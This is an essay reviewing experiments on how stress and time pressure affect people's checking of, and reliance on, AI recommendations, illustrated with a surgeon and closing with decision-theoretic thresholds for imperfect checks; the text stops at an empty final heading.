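Checking a recommendation takes several abilities that psychologists test separately. The surgeon needs working memory to keep the blood results, the ultrasound, the feel of the abdomen and the system's 90% in mind. If the first diagnosis stops fitting, she needs cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch from one line of thought to another. She also has to ignore distractions and resist habits, such as accepting whatever the screen recommends.

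*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants to estimate how stress affects each ability. The effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that stressed people did worse.

| Ability | Average effect of stress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
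| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Ignoring distracting information | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Stopping an automatic response | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

An effect of −0.20 is small. The average stressed person would score at about the 42nd percentile of unstressed people instead of the 50th. The effect on working memory was −0.30 when people had a lot to remember and close to zero otherwise, which matters for a surgeon weighing four or five findings at once.

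The other rows are less secure. The flexibility figure comes from only six studies with 280 participants, and *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* has since found that stress briefly improved people's ability to switch between tasks. The last two rows depend on how Shields and colleagues sorted the tests. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that they had put many tests in the wrong category, so their conclusion might mislead. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the sorting followed earlier research and that the evidence for Dang's alternative was weak. If the sorting is right, a stressed surgeon would find it harder to disregard a prominent but misleading number, but easier to hold back from accepting it out of habit. Without the sorting, the combined effect on both abilities was −0.08, which could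 easily be due to chance.

Cortisol alone can't explain why people think poorly under stress. In the studies that Shields and colleagues combined, larger rises in cortisol did not go with significantly larger losses of working memory. An earlier meta-analysis found that when people received cortisol as a drug, their working memory got worse within the first hour and then improved. The harm from stress instead grew as time passed.

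### Fewer alternatives, or a shallower look at more of them

A surgeon with a poorer working memory might consider fewer explanations for the pain. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a similar proposal, in which stress weakens control by the front of the brain and people decide without systematically considering all their options. There is less direct evidence for this than one might expect. *The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress* reports that people who worked under time pressure and noise focused on immediate concerns and had trouble considering several options, but it attributes this to the automated agents that worked alongside them, not to the stress.

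Studies of gambling offer indirect evidence. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (2022) summarises a 2016 meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand of 32 studies with 1,829 participants. Stress made people take more risks in tasks where risk-taking led to smaller rewards, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but had almost no effect in other tasks. Stress seems to have made it harder for people to work out which option was better, since a general taste for risk should have increased risk-taking in every task.

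The 2022 experiment itself complicates this. In it, 80 students played a card game in which the tempting decks lose money over time. Among the stressed students, those whose cortisol rose a lot chose more safely than those whose cortisol rose only a little, and so did better. Stress seems to have little effect on other choices. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pooled 14 results and found no significant effect on whether people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later.

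### Stressed students on problems with right answers

A person who bets differently under stress in a gambling task may have changed her preferences rather than her ability. Doroc and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with objectively right answers. Each question showed eight items with their weights and values. Participants had up to 40 seconds to work out whether any combination of items would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit, and earned 0.70 Australian dollars for each correct answer. Like the surgeon, they had to combine several pieces of information in their heads, though their questions involved no uncertainty.

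The 42 participants, mostly university students, each attended two laboratory sessions. In one, they went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way of causing acute stress. They had five minutes to prepare a pitch for their dream job and five minutes to deliver it to two unsmiling "experts" in lab coats, who filmed them. They then spent five minutes counting down aloud from 2,047 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. In the other session, they talked about their hobbies and counted up in fifteens with nobody watching. After the tasks in each session, they attempted 72 problems.

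The main analysis covers the 27 people whose cortisol clearly responded to the stress test. They got 79.5% of the problems right on average. For each increase of one standard deviation in their cortisol response, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1). The researchers had expected stress to do most harm on the harder problems, but in this group it did about as much harm on the easy ones. In the full sample, stress did harm mainly on the hard problems, but only on one of the three measures of stress the researchers tried.

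A loss of 1.7 points is small, but the loss was much larger on the 36% of problems where people used up their 40 seconds. On those, accuracy was 5.7 points lower in the stress session than in the control session. On the rest, it was about one point lower, which could be chance. In a later account for general readers, *Stressed and rushed?*, Doroc (2026) concludes that stress had little to no effect without time pressure.

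That conclusion is more cautious than the original paper's title and probably closer to the truth, but it comes from an unplanned analysis. The researchers didn't control who ran out of time, and people ran out more often on the hard problems, so the comparison mixes time pressure with difficulty. Experiments that impose different time limits are a better test, and Doroc and his colleagues have begun follow-up studies.

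Stressed people who ran out of time answered "no" more often, as if a combination they hadn't found didn't exist. This didn't lower their accuracy when there was no valid combination, but when there was one, accuracy fell from 83% to 57% (guessing would have scored 50%).

If the same habit carries over to checking an AI system, its effect will depend on what the reviewer is looking for. Suppose the surgeon searches the ultrasound for a sign that the system is wrong. If she runs out of time, she may conclude that there is none and operate. If she searches instead for a sign that the system is right, the same habit would lead her not to operate. Stress could therefore make people accept advice too readily in some cases and reject it in others.

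Eye-tracking data give little support to the idea that stress narrows attention. When they ran out of time, stressed participants had looked at slightly more of the eight items than unstressed participants had, and had spent less time on each visit. If anything, their attention had become shallower. But the difference in visit length disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis, and the order of the two sessions affected some of these results.

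Doroc and colleagues' findings are more about cortisol than about feeling stressed. People with a larger cortisol response rated themselves only slightly more stressed during the task, and the size of the response was almost unrelated to their negative emotions. The result also seems at odds with the card game, where stressed people with more cortisol made better choices. One study had 27 people and the other had 80, so either result could be wrong. Alternatively, cortisol may make people more cautious, which would help with decks that lose money and hurt when the right answer is "yes".

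### The inverted U

Many people believe that a moderate amount of stress is best because performance rises with alertness, peaks and then declines, tracing an upside-down U. On this view, a surgeon would check a recommendation carelessly if nothing seemed to be at stake, carefully under some pressure and badly in a panic. People usually cite an experiment that Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908.

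*Neurocognitive effects of stress* describes an experiment in which mice had to learn to tell two levels of brightness apart while researchers varied the strength of electric shocks. The mice learned best with medium-strength shocks when the two levels were hard to distinguish, but when the levels were easy to distinguish, learning improved steadily as the shocks became stronger.

In the 1950s the psychologist Donald Hebb left out the straight line and drew a single curve relating arousal to performance. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* criticises this curve as incomplete because it omits task difficulty. *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models* makes the same criticism and adds that Hebb's has been the widely accepted version for about fifty years.

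Even the full result is weak support for a general law. Yerkes and Dodson measured how quickly mice learned something new, whereas a surgeon mostly applies what she learned years ago. They also varied the strength of a punishment, which isn't the same as varying the animal's arousal. And the curve is very hard to refute in people unless somebody says beforehand where the peak lies. Otherwise, if a surgeon gets worse under stress, that can be explained by saying she was past her peak, and if she improves, by saying she hadn't reached it.

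The more modest claim, that strong stress harms performance most on difficult tasks, has better support. The psychologist Harry Harlow observed that intense painful stimulation kept monkeys from solving even moderately complex problems, though it could speed up simple avoidance learning. In people, stress impaired working memory mainly when the memory load was high. But Doroc and colleagues' mixed results for easy and hard problems count somewhat against the claim.

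### Very large rewards

Large rewards might work like strong shocks. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, with experiments in India and the United States. They offered some participants payments that were very large relative to their normal earnings, and these participants mostly performed worse. Task difficulty seemed to matter here too. American students who could earn a large reward pressed keys faster than those offered a small one, but did worse at adding numbers.

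In Enke and colleagues' later experiment in Nairobi, by contrast, very large rewards did not clearly make students worse at any of the problems. One possible reason is that many of the games in India needed quick memory or a steady hand, which nervousness can easily disrupt, while the Nairobi students solved reasoning problems at their own pace. Checking a diagnosis is more like the reasoning problems, unless the patient is deteriorating and there is little time.

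Neither experiment can show that stress caused the worse performance. Someone offered a large reward may do worse because they are distracted by thoughts of how to spend it. Participants also stood to gain money, whereas a surgeon with a dying patient is mostly trying to avoid a loss.

### Whether stress makes people follow advice

Besides weakening the check, stress could change how much the surgeon relies on the system. She may rely on it more if stress makes her doubt herself, or less if it makes her suspicious.

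The first possibility is plausible because self-doubt makes people more open to advice. In one of three studies in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people gave advice an average weight of 0.24, where 0.5 would mean averaging the advice with their own estimate. They gave advice more weight when they were less confident in themselves and when they trusted the adviser more, but this doesn't show that stress lowers confidence.

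*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) is the best-known research connecting anxiety to the ability to judge advice. It reports eight experiments in which anxious people felt less sure of themselves, sought and followed more advice, and failed to tell good advice from bad. If these findings are right, they matter a great deal for anyone who relies on a frightened reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes.

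Unfortunately, nobody should rely on the 2012 paper at present. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025, as GBH News reported in *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). The university's investigation had concluded that Gino manipulated data in at least four studies, which Gino denies. The paper has an entry on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators state the source of the data in their joint papers. Both co-authors say there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, and that they don't know about the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results, and they have posted no audit. The findings may still be true, but outsiders have no good way to check them.

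Cingl independently tested a similar idea and found no effect. A computer secretly chose one of two bags with different proportions of blue and yellow marbles. The 140 participants saw a few marbles drawn from the chosen bag and stated how likely each bag was. They then learned which bag some of the other participants thought more likely, and could revise their answer. Partway through, some participants took a group version of the Trier test, which raised their cortisol and heart rate.

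Stressed people gave other people's opinions no more weight than unstressed people did, although Cingl had expected them to give more. Their probability estimates were also no further from the correct ones. The second result is encouraging because the task is close to the surgeon's when she starts from the system's 90%, finds a soft abdomen and has to decide how much to lower the estimate. But the opinions came from fellow participants, and people may treat a system with a reputation for expertise differently.

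### Stress and AI advisers

Only a few experiments have combined stress with advice from an AI. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf put some participants through the Trier test and offered some of them money. Everyone then tried to learn a pattern over many rounds, with advice from two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable, that alternated every ten rounds.

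Stress affected how people used the reliable partner, and money affected it more, but neither had much effect on how they used the unreliable one. This suggests that stress has a selective effect, since a general increase in deference or stubbornness would probably have changed how people used both partners. A study using only bad advice could therefore miss the effect of stress.

People took longer to reject advice than to follow it, especially when it came from the reliable partner. They were slowest when both stressed and motivated by money. McGuire and Bernkopf think people deliberated more before going against the reliable partner. If overriding a reliable system takes extra thought, a surgeon with no time for it may follow the system by default, though the experiment didn't test that.

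*Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* (Yang, Zhu and Rau, 2026) found that stress lowered trust in an AI adviser. The 36 participants were split into three groups, each of which read about a COVID-19 emergency of a different severity and spent three minutes imagining themselves in it. They then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to stock, before and after hearing from the adviser, called NAO. The high-stress group rated their trust in NAO at 3.69 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.66 in the low-stress group.

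Yet the high-stress and low-stress groups did not differ significantly in how often they took NAO's advice. When choosing supplies for a group, high-stress participants switched to NAO's choice in 55% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, against 30% for low-stress participants. With twelve people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. Still, six of the high-stress participants said in interviews that they relied on NAO more when choosing for others, because they thought it would know better than they did what most people need. This would be worth testing properly, because surgeons always choose for somebody else.

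The researchers also measured blood oxygen at 19 points across the front of the brain. When NAO's advice arrived, the number of active points fell from nine to four in the high-stress group and rose from three to seven in the low-stress group. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect lower trust, but it could equally mean that stressed people put less thought into the advice. Counting active points is also a crude way to compare such small groups.

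The study also has more basic weaknesses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reading a text was an inadequate way of causing stress. The choices had no correct answers, so nobody can tell whether participants were right to take or refuse NAO's advice. The study does show that asking stressed people how much they trust a system may be a poor guide to whether they will follow it. Earlier research cited by Yang and colleagues found that stress reduced both trust in automated systems and reliance on them.

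### From students to surgeons

None of these experiments tested experienced professionals under stress using a modern AI system in their own work. We therefore can't be sure how badly stress would impair a surgeon's ability to check the system's recommendations, and we are even less sure whether it would make her follow them more or less often.

Experience should protect her to some extent. She is less likely than a student to judge that she can't handle the situation, and what is difficult for a student may be routine for her. Doroc and colleagues found tentative signs that stress did most harm to the people who performed best without it, which would be worrying if it applied to experts. But this pattern could arise partly by chance, because the people who score highest in one session have usually had some luck and tend to score lower in another, with or without stress.

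The source of the stress may matter as much as experience. According to the leading theory that Shields and colleagues describe, stress directs a person's limited mental resources toward whatever is causing it. In Doroc and colleagues' experiment, the cause was a mock interview unrelated to the problems that followed, so thinking about it could not help participants solve them. The surgeon's stress, however, comes from the patient she is trying to diagnose. It could make her examine him more closely, or it could fix her attention on his falling blood pressure and leave little for checking whether the system has misread the scan.

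## How time pressure changes reliance on AI advice

A calm surgeon can still have too little time to check an AI recommendation. Suppose rereading the blood results, looking at the ultrasound again, examining the abdomen and phoning a colleague would take her ten minutes, but the patient can wait only four. Stress might make her do each step less well, but the deadline forces her to skip some steps even if she is thinking clearly. It also makes the system's answer more attractive, because it is already on the screen and takes no time to accept. Stress and deadlines may also do the most harm when combined, as in Doroc and colleagues' experiment.

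Evidence on whether people rely more on AI when they are in a hurry is mixed, partly because a deadline can also make them stick to an answer of their own. *Offloading Score* (2026) assumes that hurried people do rely on AI more, and uses this assumption to test a new measure of reliance. Forty people built web applications with AI tools, half of them in one hour and half in four. Under the assumption, a valid measure would give the one-hour group a higher score.

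### The first answer tends to win

People often make a judgment by starting from one figure, called an anchor, and adjusting it until the result seems right. Adjusting takes effort, and people who are short of time may stop too early, as Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. The anchor can be an AI recommendation or the reviewer's own first impression.

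*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that fit this account. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of each task, and those who had more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those who had more time were more likely to switch to it. Time pressure therefore favoured the AI's prediction in the first experiment and the person's own decision in the second, though Cao and colleagues' results also varied with the task and with when the time pressure began. A deadline should push the surgeon toward the system's view if she reads "90%" before examining the patient, and toward her own if she has already examined him and made up her mind.

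Swaroop and colleagues compared showing people AI advice before and after they gave a first answer. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation before deciding, some saw them only after giving a first answer, and others had a mixture or no help. In one experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with a timer on every puzzle or without one. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster than the others and accepted more wrong advice. Their overall accuracy was similar to that of the other groups, presumably because they also accepted more of the good advice. Without time pressure, the differences in speed and acceptance of wrong advice did not appear.

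In another experiment, the researchers switched the timer on and off every five minutes for 159 people. After people had worked against the timer, they behaved much the same way without it. If this happens in hospitals, a surgeon who gets used to accepting recommendations on a busy night could keep doing so on a quiet one.

People who often accepted wrong advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis, those who seldom over-relied did better with the AI than either the AI alone or people without it, whereas frequent over-reliers did not. Swaroop and colleagues suggest slowing over-reliers down by showing them the advice only after they have given a first answer. This takes longer, so it makes sense for harder cases, where the AI is more likely to be wrong.

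### Pathologists with ten seconds

The alien puzzles tested laypeople, whereas *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 professionals who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants first worked alone, and two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI's estimate. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

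The researchers measured how much weight each person gave the AI:

weight = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist's final answer is 30%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 10/20, or 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

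This change is small, and the formula counts any change in an estimate as reliance, even one away from the AI's figure. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so we don't know how far the estimates would have drifted in two weeks anyway. Hurried estimates probably vary more, so the countdown could have raised the average without increasing the AI's influence. A separate regression that accounts for direction gives some evidence that reliance did increase. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the person's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

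Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases of automation bias, using a strict definition based on the minimum of 25% tumour cells that one kind of DNA test needs. A case counted if a pathologist's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the pathologist then switched to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, good advice corrected a mistake. Judged by the 25% threshold alone, the AI's advice led to slightly more mistakes than it corrected, even though it reduced the pathologists' average error.

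Automation bias occurred 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, so the countdown did not make it more common. In those cases, the final answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues infer that time pressure makes the bias more severe. But the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each condition, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

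The AI's advice raised people's average confidence from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5. People who were surer of their unaided estimates gave the advice slightly less weight, while those who were surer of their assisted estimates gave it more. In the second case, confidence may have increased reliance, but it is at least as likely that reliance increased confidence, because agreeing with a computer can make people feel surer. Experience mattered more than the countdown did. On a four-level scale from under 5 years to over 15, each level up was associated with a weight about 0.06 lower, so the least and most experienced people differed by about 0.18.

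The extra weight the pathologists gave the AI's advice under the countdown may not have been a mistake. When they worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, but it did not change the AI's estimates. People should rely more on advice when their own judgment gets worse and the advice does not. With the AI's help, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, so the advice seems to have offset most of the harm, though the study was too small to establish this.

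### The clock compared with money at risk

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested a deadline and a financial penalty on the same people. They recruited 302 participants for Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review task, again with a program that was wrong on half of the reviews shown. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three conditions:

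- A right answer earned 50 cents.
- A right answer earned 50 cents and a wrong one lost 80 cents.
- A right answer earned 50 cents, but only within 30 seconds.

The penalty raised the stakes without changing the threshold. Participants had to answer, so their best choice was still the verdict that seemed more likely, but the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer rose from 50 cents to $1.30. They responded by spending 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Their accuracy hardly changed, similar to the results on most of the problems in Enke and colleagues' Nairobi experiment.

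The time limit did more harm. Participants rushed, averaging about 20 seconds per review, and their accuracy fell slightly. The limit should have made little difference on a typical review, since reviews took about 30 seconds in the other two conditions. The harm was clearest among people who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT alongside the program's verdict. Under the time limit, they switched to correct advice less often and abandoned more of their own correct answers.

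Haduong and Smith attribute this to heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant did report that in the timed cases they "just went with it". But heavier reliance alone would have led participants to accept more of the good advice as well as more of the bad. They accepted less of the good advice, so they seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

The paper's first version, from 2024, concluded that pressure led people to use AI advice more appropriately, but the revised 2025 version, which supplies the figures above, found mostly harm. The effects of the penalty were small and varied with the kind of explanation people saw, so neither version is good evidence that risking money helps or hurts. The evidence that time pressure hurts is stronger because the harm was more consistent. It is also consistent with an experiment that Salatino and colleagues describe, in which people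 had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. The shorter time hurt performance with or without a computer's recommendations, and people agreed with many of the recommendations that were wrong.

### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

The largest set of experiments, with 1,372 participants, is in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

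In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised confidence from 65% to 77%, although half its answers were wrong.

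The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The third offered some of its 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. The first two rows of the table cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds | No incentive | Money and feedback |
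|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot. Instead, people under time pressure did not consult it more or follow more of its wrong answers, and they followed fewer of its right ones. The design of the puzzles may explain this. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one most people think of first, so a hurried person who ignored the chatbot and went with a hunch would seem to have followed its bad advice. When the chatbot was right, the same hunch would look like a rejection of its advice. The rates for wrong answers therefore probably overstate the chatbot's influence, with or without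 time pressure.

Time pressure did make people worse at correcting the chatbot. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases, a drop of about 12 percentage points. They rejected its answer but gave a different wrong one in 13.8% of cases, a rise of about 8 points. Some people evidently had time to suspect the chatbot but not to solve the puzzle. A surgeon with four minutes might likewise doubt that the bowel is perforated but not have time to find out what else is wrong.

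Money and feedback together had a much better effect. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers instead of 20.0% and followed slightly more of the right ones, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad. Money alone had some effect in the film experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, but feedback probably accounted for much of the improvement here, because it showed people within minutes that the chatbot was unreliable and that their first hunches were often wrong. A surgeon may not get such feedback. Even with money and instant feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

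### Emergency doctors and late advice

Mastrianni and colleagues studied 35 surgeons, physicians and other qualified staff from six American health systems. Participants worked through 12 simulated emergencies, based on real cases of injured children and chosen because the right decision was hard to determine. In each one, a recorded voice reported the findings for about 90 seconds. Participants had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery.

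For some cases they had no AI support. For others, a display summarised the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. For the rest, the same display also gave a risk estimate and an explicit recommendation on each decision once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made 75% of its recommendations correct.

With the summary and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as with no AI (confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which could be chance (0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant, so this result does not establish that adding the recommendations helped. Participants were also about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right, which would be unexpected if they benefited from following it.

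The timing raises further doubt. Among answers that participants settled on before the voice finished, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with only a summary, even though the two displays worked in the same way up to that point. Part of the gap arises because wrong answers that participants later corrected don't count as early ones. The study is therefore decent evidence that AI support can help experts who are short of time, but weak evidence that they need explicit recommendations.

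In 134 of 408 decisions, about a third, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. About half of all first answers came before the voice had reported what the doctors found when they examined the child. Like the people judging hotel reviews, participants generally stopped sooner than they had to, and they ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions.

When a recommendation appeared after participants had given a first answer, they seldom changed it. They corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 15 of 66 cases (23%) and kept a right answer despite bad advice in 29 of 31 (94%). Schemmer and colleagues' laypeople, who had no time limit, scored about 30% and 72% on the same two measures. The emergency staff hardly over-relied on advice, but they rejected most of the advice that would have helped them. Anchoring on their first answers could explain this, as could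 experts' trust in their training. The study can't separate the two explanations because every case had a time limit.

Participants' comments suggest other reasons. Twelve said they had ignored the recommendations, some because they didn't know how the developers had trained the system. Others valued a conflicting recommendation because it made them stop and think. Several worried about the legal consequences of overriding a recommendation.

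Showing the recommendation earlier would give it more influence, but the system would have less information to base it on. In the surgeon's case, the blood results and ultrasound are available before she arrives, so the system can give its best answer immediately. For a child who has just arrived by ambulance, an early recommendation could be a guess that everyone anchors on.

### When following quickly is right

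Time pressure weakens a reviewer's own judgment but usually doesn't affect the system's, so following the system can become the better policy even when the system is poor. In Shaw and Nave's study, the chatbot was right only half the time, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, provided they had time to consult it and type. Under the 30-second limit, people with access to the chatbot scored 38.9%, and people working alone scored 32.6%. Copying every answer would have beaten both averages, even though the usual definition would count it as over-reliance on the half of the puzzles the chatbot got wrong.

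A surgeon who has time for a check should act without one only when her confidence is above 1 − c/H, where c is the harm from checking, including delay, and H is the harm from a needless operation. Suppose that H = 10 and that she is 90% sure the operation is needed. A perfect check would prevent an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of harm by avoiding needless operations. A four-minute phone call that settled the question would therefore be worth making if and only if each minute of delay did less than 0.25 units of harm.

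The cost of delay can also fall on other patients. Imagine an emergency doctor with an hour left on her shift and 30 patients waiting, each with a recommendation from a system that is right 90% of the time. A perfect check takes six minutes per patient, and accepting the recommendation and acting on it takes two. If she checks everyone, she sees ten patients, acts on the nine correct recommendations and gains 9B. If she checks nobody, she sees all 30, gains 27B from the correct recommendations and loses 3H from the wrong ones. Counting a patient she doesn't reach as zero, she should skip the checks when

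27B − 3H > 9B

which means when H is less than six times B. If the system is right only 70% of the time, the comparison is between 21B − 9H and 7B, and she should skip the checks only when H is less than about 1.6 times B. A less reliable system makes haste worthwhile only for milder errors.

Both calculations assume that the reviewer knows how reliable the system is. Most participants in these experiments did not, so the number of wrong answers they accepted is weak evidence of how people would treat a system with a published record. The calculations also depend on how much time is actually available, and people seem to judge that badly. The hotel-review participants left a third of their 30 seconds unused, and many of the emergency staff decided before hearing the examination findings. If the surgeon's patient can safely wait four minutes and the phone call takes two, the surgeon has time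 to make the call, even if they feel rushed.

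## How an unreliable check changes the rule

The colleague who answers the surgeon's phone call may be half asleep, and the surgeon may misread the ultrasound a second time. A check can therefore let a wrong recommendation through or make her reject a right one.

Let d be the probability that the check catches a wrong recommendation, and f the probability that it wrongly rejects a right one. The surgeon pays c whenever she checks, and she operates only if the recommendation passes. A right recommendation passes with probability 1 − f and brings the benefit B. A wrong one slips through with probability 1 − d and does the harm H. On average, then, checking is worth

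p(1 − f)B − (1 − p)(1 − d)H − c

Kohn sets out the same calculation for an imperfect medical test, counting losses instead of gains. Checking is better than setting the recommendation aside when it is worth more than zero. Collecting the terms in p gives the lower boundary:

p > [(1 − d)H + c] / [(1 − f)B + (1 − d)H]

To compare checking with acting unchecked, subtract pB − (1 − p)H from the value of checking. This leaves (1 − p)dH − pfB − c, which is the harm the check prevents, minus the benefit it throws away and the cost of doing it. The result is positive when

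p < (dH − c) / (dH + fB)

With d = 1 and f = 0, the two boundaries become c/B and 1 − c/H, the ones for a perfect check.

### A rested and a strained reviewer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient is frail, so B = 20 and H = 200, and that each check subtracts 1 from the net benefit. Without a check, the surgeon should operate when confidence in the recommendation is above 200/220, or about 0.91. When rested, she catches 90% of wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of right ones, but when strained she catches only 50% of wrong ones and rejects 15% of right ones.

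| Check | d | f | Set aside below | Act unchecked above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.995 |
| Rested reviewer | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Strained reviewer | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The drop from 0.9 to 0.5 is much larger than the average effect of stress in experiments, so the strained reviewer is best imagined as tired, rushed and stressed all at once. The next table gives the average value of her options at three levels of confidence. Setting the recommendation aside is always worth 0.

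| Confidence | Act unchecked | Check when rested | Check when strained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −46 | 6.3 | −19.1 |
| 0.90 | −2 | 14.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.97 | 13.4 | 16.8 | 12.5 |

A surgeon whose confidence in a recommendation is 0.70 should check it if she is rested but drop it without checking if she is strained. If the recommendation passes a check she does while rested, her confidence rises to about 0.96, above the 0.91 she needs to operate. If it passes a check she does while strained, her confidence rises only to about 0.80, which is too low to operate, so that check isn't worth doing. Strain therefore raises the minimum confidence at which a recommendation is worth pursuing, in this case from 0.54 to 0.86.

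When confidence is very high, strain makes the check less useful for a different reason. A strained surgeon often objects to good recommendations, so if she finds fault with one at a confidence of 0.99, she should still be about 97% sure that it is right, and she should operate whatever the check shows.

Acting at once has become the best choice only because her check has got worse. Operating unchecked is no safer than before. Whether she is rested or strained, acting at once at 0.97 is worth 13.4, and three patients in a hundred will have a needless operation. If a rested colleague can do the check instead, at the same cost, checking is worth 16.8.

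Strain can also favour operating. For a fit patient with B = 200 and H = 20, the threshold without a check, H/(H + B), is about 0.09. A rested surgeon should check when her confidence is between 0.02 and 0.61, and a strained one only when it is between 0.06 and 0.23. At a confidence of 0.50, the strained surgeon should operate without checking. As a surgeon's check becomes less reliable, both boundaries move toward H/(H + B).

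An unreliable check also weakens the link between higher stakes and more checking. If B and H for the frail patient grow tenfold while c stays at 1, the range for a perfect check widens to 0.005–0.9995. The strained surgeon's range hardly changes, from 0.863–0.961 to 0.856–0.970, because her own errors limit it and their consequences grow with the stakes.

### When the reviewer sees the same bad data

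So far d has been a single number, but a reviewer may catch some kinds of error well and others not at all. Suppose half of the system's wrong recommendations come from bad data, such as another patient's blood results filed under this patient's name. A surgeon who reads the same results will also be misled. If she catches 90% of the other errors and none of the bad-data ones, her overall d is 0.45, however rested she is. With f still at 0.05, she should check only when the system's confidence is between 0.86 and 0.98.

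The danger is that she doesn't know this. She believes a passed check raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.96, but it only raises it to 0.80. She expects the policy of checking and then operating to gain 6.3 per patient, when it actually loses 20.7. She has treated her agreement with the system as new evidence, although much of that agreement reflects the same data.

New evidence can solve this problem if it comes from a different source. An abdominal exam doesn't depend on the laboratory's labels, and neither does a fresh blood sample. At a confidence of 0.90, restoring d from 0.45 to 0.90 raises the value of checking from 5.1 to 14.1, so she should accept up to 9 more units of loss, mostly from delay, to get independent evidence.

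People who have independent evidence don't always use it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which students monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a computerised aid. Those with the aid knew that it sometimes made mistakes and that their gauges and map never did. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. These students followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions, which gives a d of about 0.35 even though a perfect check was on the same screen.

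### How good real checks are

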